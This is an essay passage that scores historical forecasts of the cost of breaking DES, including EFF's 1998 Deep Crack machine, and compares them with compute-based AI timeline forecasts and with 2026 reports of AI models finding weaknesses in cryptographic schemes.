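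EFF's *Cracking DES* (1998) describes how an ordinary PC controls the search while custom chips do nearly all the computation. The PC gives the chips two blocks of ciphertext, a starting key for each search unit, and a table of the characters that might appear in the message. Each of a chip's 24 search units decrypts the first block with its current key and checks whether all eight resulting characters are in the table. If any is missing, the unit adds one to the key and tries again. Otherwise, it decrypts the second block with the same key, and it stops to alert the PC only if that block passes too.

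For ordinary text, the table allows about a quarter of the 256 possible values. A wrong key therefore passes the first check about once in 4^8 = 65,536 tries, and both checks about once in 4.3 billion. Over all 2^56 keys, this leaves about 17 million, which the PC can easily examine. The machine can therefore attack a message without anyone knowing its exact wording. In tests, it found the keys to Word and Excel files when the operators knew only which program had created the files.

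Each search unit takes 16 clock ticks to test a key. At 40 megahertz, that is 2.5 million keys per second, so a chip's 24 units test 60 million, only slightly more than the chip Wiener had designed five years earlier. The designers' account, Rambus' *Record Breaking DES Key Search Completed*, says the cabinets held 29 boards, which at 64 chips per board makes 1,856 chips.

The search for RSA's third DES key began on the morning of 13 July 1998. According to EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998), 26 boards were running at the start and 27 at the end. About a tenth of the search units on those boards were idle. The machine found the key after 56 hours. It tested an average of 88.8 billion keys per second and had reached 92.6 billion per second by the end.

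It had tried 24.8% of the keys, so it was fairly lucky. At the final speed, an average search would take

3.6 × 10^16 ÷ 9.26 × 10^10 = 389,000 seconds, or 4.5 days,

and trying every key would take nine. Faults in the first batch of chips also made the machine up to three times slower on some problems, which no paper design would have revealed.

EFF budgeted $210,000, of which $80,000 paid for design, integration and testing and $130,000 for materials. Volunteers wrote the control software. The designers say instead that most of the expense was one-time research and design. Both could be right if EFF counted the chip maker's set-up charges as materials, but neither account says so. EFF gives the final cost only as "well under" $250,000. Taking that as an upper limit,

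$250,000 ÷ 88,800 million keys per second = $2.80 per million

$2.80 × 1,000,000 = $2.8 million for a machine as fast as Diffie and Hellman's.

This is about a seventh of their 1977 figure, or about a nineteenth after adjusting for inflation, since consumer prices rose about 2.7-fold over those years.

Lenstra and Verheul, in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, compared Deep Crack with the trend in chip prices and found it 24 times slower than a machine of its cost should have been. Kocher told them that this was because the project was so small, and that each doubling of the budget would have quadrupled the speed. If he was right, a machine that could break DES in a day would have cost about $840,000 instead of $2.8 million, though both figures are well above the forecast of $200,000.

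### What happened to DES

In January 1999, Deep Crack and nearly 100,000 PCs from distributed.net found another key in 22 hours and 15 minutes. EFF's *Cracking DES* web page gives their combined speed at the end as 245 billion keys per second. This search was also lucky, because it found the key after covering only 22% of the possible keys. An average search would have taken about two days. *History of Cryptographic Key Sizes* (Smart and Thomé, 2021) credits the 22-hour result to Deep Crack alone, but Deep Crack contributed less than half of the speed.

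NIST had already begun looking for a replacement in 1997. When it reissued DES in October 1999, it recommended triple DES, which applies the cipher three times. In 2000 it chose the cipher that became the Advanced Encryption Standard, whose shortest key is 128 bits. It withdrew DES in 2005. Landau wrote in 2000 that DES had stayed strong until the mid-1990s, several times longer than the government had reason to expect. "Several times" seems exaggerated, because most of the original official estimates were 10 to 15 years.

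Searching for a DES key kept getting cheaper. Smart and Thomé describe COPACOBANA, a machine built in 2006 from reprogrammable chips, which cost about $10,000 and found a key in 6.4 days. If 6.4 days is the average, the machine cost about 15 cents for each million keys it could test per second. By 2018 anyone could find a key by renting about $4,500 of cloud computing, close to the cost per key that Diffie and Hellman estimated in 1977, but without buying a machine.

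### Scoring the forecasts

The scores are also affected by a 1980 revision of the 1977 design, which Lenstra and Verheul attribute to Diffie. They report that it called for a $50 million machine that takes two days. They treat the two days as an average, which makes the cost $240 per million keys per second, twelve times the original figure. This is a second-hand report of an internal document, but it fits the later designs well. If the cost halves every 18 months from $240 in 1980, it reaches $38 in 1984, compared with $35 for Hoornaert's design, and 59 cents in 1993, compared with 35 cents for Wiener's.

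None of the sources calculates the scores below. They come from dividing each machine's price by its search rate and comparing the results.

| Forecast | Dollars per million keys per second | Closest evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffie and Hellman: $20 million machine possible in 1977 | 20 | Diffie's 1980 revision, 240; Hoornaert, 35 | Probably at least 10 times too cheap |
| Diffie and Hellman: $200,000 machine by 1986–89 | 0.20 | Wiener (1993), 0.35; COPACOBANA (2006), 0.15 | 5 to 8 years late on paper, 17 to 20 as a working machine |
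| Diffie and Hellman: cost halves every 18 months | – | 240 in 1980 to 0.35 in 1993 | Close: about every 17 months |
| McDonald: $1 million machine takes 33 days in 1984 | 40 | Hoornaert, 35 | Within 15% |
| August 1976 panel: $72 million, ready in 1990 | 72 | Hoornaert, 35 | About twice too expensive; date untested |
| Tuchman: $200 million, and nobody would try | 200 | Diffie's 1980 revision, 240; Deep Crack | Price plausible for 1980; wrong that nobody would try |
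| Diffie: computers built for other work, in under 25 years | – | Internet search after 21 years | Correct, loosely read |
| Jueneman: a key per hour for $500,000 in 1985 | 0.05 | Hoornaert, 35 | 700 times too cheap |
| Blaze and colleagues: custom chips, 1996 | 0.10 | Deep Crack, 2.80 | 28 times too cheap for a small buyer |
| Unsigned reply to Congress: Cray computer, 1996 | 16,000 | Deep Crack, 2.80 | Nearly 6,000 times too expensive |

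The date for the $200,000 machine is based on the assumption that Wiener's figure of 35 cents continued to halve every 18 months, reaching 20 cents in late 1994. His design came close a year earlier, at about $350,000 for a one-day machine, but that price excludes development costs.

Diffie and Hellman seem to have been right about how fast the cost would fall and wrong about the starting price. But the evidence for the rate is weaker than it looks. It depends on starting from Diffie's revised figure; measured from the original $20, the cost halved only about every 33 months. It also depends on ending with Wiener's design, because ending a year earlier, with Eberle's $19, would have made the forecast look badly wrong.

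McDonald's forecast succeeded partly by luck. He imagined 1,000 devices, each a hundred times faster than those of 1976, but Hoornaert's machine reached almost the same total speed with 25,000 much slower chips. Diffie's warning about computers built for other work also came true in a form he hadn't described, as a network of volunteers who advertised what they were doing.

Deep Crack provides little evidence about the disputes of the 1970s. It used chips from the late 1990s, so it can't show that anyone could have built a one-day machine for $20 million in 1977, and the designs of the 1980s suggest that no one could have. It is also consistent with the panel's date of 1990, since it came eight years later and still needed nine days to try every key.

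EFF's 1998 machine refuted the higher official figures of the 1990s. Four months after Litt told the Senate that the FBI lacked the resources for a DES key search, EFF completed one in less than three days. The unsigned reply had estimated that custom chips would cost $1,000 each and development $10 million. EFF's project cost less than $135 per chip, including the design work.

These dates all come from published work, which would not include a secret machine. EFF guessed that NSA was already on its fourth or fifth generation of search machines, but offered no evidence beyond the agency's budget and mission. Lenstra and Verheul repeat a story from Wiener that, after he presented his design in 1993, someone offered him a similar five-year-old machine for 85% of the price. The offer may have been a joke. If it was real, a machine with price-performance close to the $200,000 forecast existed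 in 1988, within Diffie and Hellman's deadline and two years before the panel thought a one-day search would be possible.

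## What the episode can show about forecasting AI from computing power

Nobody seems to have published an argument that uses DES or Deep Crack as a precedent for forecasting AI from computing power, so the comparison has to start from the forecasts themselves. The nearest examples use cryptography to make other points. *Restricting dangerous research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the US government's controls on cryptography as a precedent for restricting research. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) covers 20 attempts to deal with a problem at least a decade ahead and rates six as promising for further study. One of the six is the development of ciphers that can resist quantum computers, but none is about DES.

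### From computing power to a date

Both kinds of forecast multiply a budget by price-performance, the amount of computation that a dollar buys. The result is the computation someone can afford, and the forecast date is the year in which it reaches the amount required. If price-performance rises tenfold every five years, as Diffie and Hellman assumed, then

years to wait = 5 × log10(required computation ÷ computation affordable now).

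The logarithm of 100 is 2, so the hundredfold fall in price that they forecast takes ten years.

The NBS panel priced the machine at $72 million instead of $20 million, which moves the date by only

5 × log10(72 ÷ 20) = 2.8 years.

An error of ten orders of magnitude in the required computation would move the date by 5 × 10 = 50 years.

Nobody could have made an error that large about DES. Finding a 56-bit key takes at most 2^56 trial encryptions, the chips can divide the work without communicating, and it is clear whether the machine has found the key. People could disagree only about the price, the date and whether anyone would pay. Cryptographers published shortcut attacks on DES in the 1990s, but these needed trillions of blocks encrypted under the same key, so brute force remained the practical method.

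For AI, the required computation is a guess, and people disagree about what would count as success. The chips that train a large model also have to exchange results constantly, so adding more of them doesn't speed up the work as simply as it does in a key search. Only willingness to pay is less in doubt than it was for DES, because companies are already spending the money.

### Cotra's biological anchors

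Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the missing number in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). TAI stands for transformative AI, roughly AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used six comparisons with biology, or "anchors", and gave the most weight to three based on the human brain.

These three start from an estimate that the brain performs about 10^15 operations per second. Cotra allowed ten times as many for an artificial system, to reflect how sophisticated the designs of 2020 seemed to be. Existing neural networks have a fairly stable ratio of operations to parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. From that ratio, Cotra estimated that the system would need about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Past trends then suggest how many training examples a network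 of that size needs, and

training compute = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples.

The seconds measure experience at human speed. Cotra calls the middle term the effective horizon length, which is roughly how long a system must act before it is possible to tell whether it did well. This takes almost no time for a system that predicts the next word, but might take months for one that runs a research project.

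Cotra considered values from one second to several years plausible and called this the largest source of uncertainty. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so this term alone can change the answer by more than seven orders of magnitude. The median estimates for the three brain anchors therefore range from about 10^31 to 10^38 operations. Another anchor, the computation done by all animal brains over evolutionary history, is even higher.

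Cotra then combined the anchors into a weighted average and estimated when that much computation would be affordable, allowing for cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms. The central forecast fell in the 2050s.

At Diffie and Hellman's rate, the seven orders of magnitude between the brain anchors would take 35 years to cover. That uncertainty was not the main source of the forecast's error.

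### What the retrospective found

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, written in 2026, credits Cotra with predicting that more computation would keep producing better AI, and with getting close on how fast spending would grow and chip prices would fall. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train, so the forecast had to cover about twelve orders of magnitude. The retrospective also finds that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain with a horizon of hours to days, would barely change the result.

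The large error was in algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lowers the computation needed for a given result. Cotra forecast about 30% a year, and the actual rate was about 200%. The research group Epoch supplied the figures for 2020 to 2025, and John Crox used them in 2025 to grade Tom Davidson's later version of the model.

Cotra had relied mainly on one paper, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but can't yet measure progress towards a transformative system. Her forecast of 30% a year means halving every 32 months, while the actual rate means halving about every seven and a half months. Even without her adjustment, she would have forecast less than half the actual rate. Astral Codex Ten attributes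 this to the choice of benchmark, because researchers had by then found most of the easy savings on image recognition, while the most advanced AI still had plenty of room to improve.

Cotra had warned readers about this part of the forecast, writing that "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". The pseudonymous critic Nostalgebraist also considered it a weak point, but his main complaint was that the model depended on Moore's law, the long-running fall in the cost of chips. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research objected that Cotra had entered growth rates as single numbers instead of ranges, which made the forecast overconfident. The forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that are now typical.

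Better algorithms have the same effect as more chips, so forecasters combine the two as "effective compute". Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. The table applies the earlier formula at these two rates and at the 1977 rate. The 1977 rate covers only the price of hardware, while the other two also include larger budgets and better algorithms.

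| Gap or error | Tenfold every five years (1977) | 3.6-fold a year (forecast) | 10.7-fold a year (actual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million or $72 million | 2.8 years | 1 year | 6 months |
| 10^31 or 10^38 operations | 35 years | 13 years | 7 years |
| Ten orders of magnitude | 50 years | 18 years | 10 years |
| Twelve orders of magnitude | 60 years | 22 years | 12 years |

Counting from 2020, the last row gives about 2042 at the forecast rate and 2032 at the actual one. These dates are close to the full model's results. Davidson's median was 2043, and Crox's rerun with Epoch's numbers gave 2030. Cotra's own date was later than this simple division gives. So when growth is fast, even an enormous error in the required computation moves the forecast date by less than a decade, and an error in the growth rate can move it more.

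Davidson had added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which made the predicted date ten years earlier. But Astral Codex Ten says this effect had barely begun, so it can't explain why progress has been faster than forecast.

Compute-based forecasts therefore seem to have been late. Nobody can score Cotra's date until the event happens, so the retrospective compares it with newer forecasts, which could also be wrong. But the yearly growth rates are already known, and they were well above what Cotra and Davidson expected. What AI systems can do also makes the 2050s look too late. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, and an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

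The DES forecast and Cotra's AI forecast were wrong in opposite directions. Diffie and Hellman set their starting price too low, so the $200,000 machine came later than they predicted. AI has advanced sooner than Cotra predicted because she assumed too low a rate of improvement. The DES case gives no reason to make an AI forecast earlier or later.

### When someone finds a better method

Another 1977 forecast, about the encryption method RSA, failed much more badly than Diffie and Hellman's. RSA, which appeared that year, lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) explains that RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring, which means finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a larger number. By the usual account, Ronald Rivest, one of RSA's three inventors, estimated that factoring a number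 of about 129 digits would take 40 quadrillion years. In 1994, volunteers using computers connected over the Internet factored the inventors' 129-digit challenge number in about eight months.

That is faster by a factor of about 6 × 10^16. Seventeen years of falling prices, at tenfold every five years, explain a factor of only about 2,500. Even if the volunteers had a thousand times as much hardware as Rivest imagined, more than ten orders of magnitude remain unexplained. Mathematicians had found much better ways to factor numbers, including the quadratic sieve, which the 1994 team used. The original estimate may also have been far too high even for the methods of 1977, so the gap can't be attributed to algorithmic progress alone. Still, no forecast based on hardware prices could have come close to the actual time.

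AI systems have now begun to find shortcuts of this kind. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview noticed that the mathematical structure behind HAWK has a symmetry that nobody had exploited. With occasional guidance from a researcher who was not a specialist in the field, it took about 60 hours and $100,000 to develop and check the attack. For the smallest version of HAWK, the cost of finding a key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38:

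2^64 ÷ 2^38 = 2^26, or about 67 million

26 halvings × 18 months = 39 years.

By Diffie and Hellman's rate, hardware would have needed 39 years to bring the same saving.

The attack did little practical damage because nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems, and its larger keys remain impractical to attack. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, writes that the designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme. Roberta Faux of the security company Arqit told Live Science (*AI found a weakness*) that the attack had competently combined existing tools, and that perhaps a few dozen people in the world seriously examine such a candidate. If Faux is right, the two years of review were weaker evidence of HAWK's strength than they seemed. Forecasters cannot look up how many good ideas remain untried the way they can look up the price of chips.

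Claude had less success against AES, the cipher that replaced DES. It sped up the best attack on a weakened version, which has seven rounds instead of ten, by a factor of 200 to 800. But the attacker would still need the encryptions of 2^105 chosen blocks, and the attack doesn't work on the full cipher. AI Frontiers gives a reason to expect this difference. There are many ways to scramble data under a shared key, and a designer can easily make the scrambling more complicated. Methods like RSA need problems with a very particular structure, and attackers can sometimes exploit that structure. In 2022, an attack that took an hour on an ordinary PC broke SIKE, a candidate for a US standard that had passed earlier rounds of review.

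DES is like AES in this respect, so it was an unusually good subject for a forecast based on hardware. AI training looks more like factoring, because the computation it needs depends on the best method found so far. Even for DES, a single design idea could make a large difference. Wiener's assembly-line chip accounted for most of the 55-fold drop in estimated cost between 1992 and 1993. At the rate of decline assumed in the 1977 estimate, a drop that large would have taken nearly nine years.

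A better method doesn't always bring the date forward, though. In November 2026 Anthropic announced an attack on lattice cryptography, the basis of several new standards meant to resist quantum computers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by outside cryptographers, found that the method scales much better than earlier ones as one dimension of the problem grows. At the sizes used in practice, however, it would need more than 2^1000 steps on a quantum computer, far more than earlier attacks need.

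Progress on factoring has come from both hardware and methods. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that in September an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics chips to factor a 270-digit number. The use of idle chips matches Diffie's 1976 warning about diverted computers. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that in November AI agents working with cryptographers found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit RSA keys, an older size of about 308 digits.

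A more serious case became public in December, when Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, but they moved their own switch to quantum-resistant methods from several years away to the first half of 2027. The government had set its deadlines for the same switch between 2030 and 2035, and the main worry had been the arrival of quantum computers, which depends on hardware. The companies are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't calculate the cost of an attack the way Saltzer and the NBS panel could for DES.

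### Whether DES is a fair example

DES may be famous because its critics turned out to be right. Anyone who picks it as a precedent for that reason learns nothing about how often such forecasts succeed. A fair test would need a list of forecasts compiled before anyone knew the results. It would include Rivest's estimate and Jueneman's little-remembered 1981 forecast, which put the cost of breaking DES far too low.

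Much of the history also comes from the critics. Diffie wrote his foreword for EFF's book about its own machine, and in it he was too generous to another of Jueneman's forecasts. He also made the gloomier prediction that people had invested so much in the equipment that they would go on using DES for decades, "convincing themselves that it is adequate for their needs". NIST withdrew the standard seven years later, although that doesn't show when people stopped using it.

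DES doesn't show officials going wrong when a cost estimate is sound, because the $20 million estimate was probably at least ten times too low. Had it been sound, this one case would have been enough to show that such a mistake can happen, however the case was selected. The NBS panel had good reason to doubt the $10 chip, but NBS overestimated how much that doubt mattered. It used the higher estimate of $72 million to defend a key that was supposed to last 10 to 15 years, when falling hardware prices would cover the difference between the two estimates in less than three.

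The reply works better for the 1990s. Blaze and colleagues' estimate was much closer than that of the unsigned letter to Congress, which was based on a general-purpose supercomputer that no sensible attacker would have used. Judging future AI by the cost of training it with today's algorithms would be a similar mistake.

The DES episode doesn't show that officials usually play down such risks. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on 2 December 2026 NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. The same day, NSA and two other agencies said that the AI companies' discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat.
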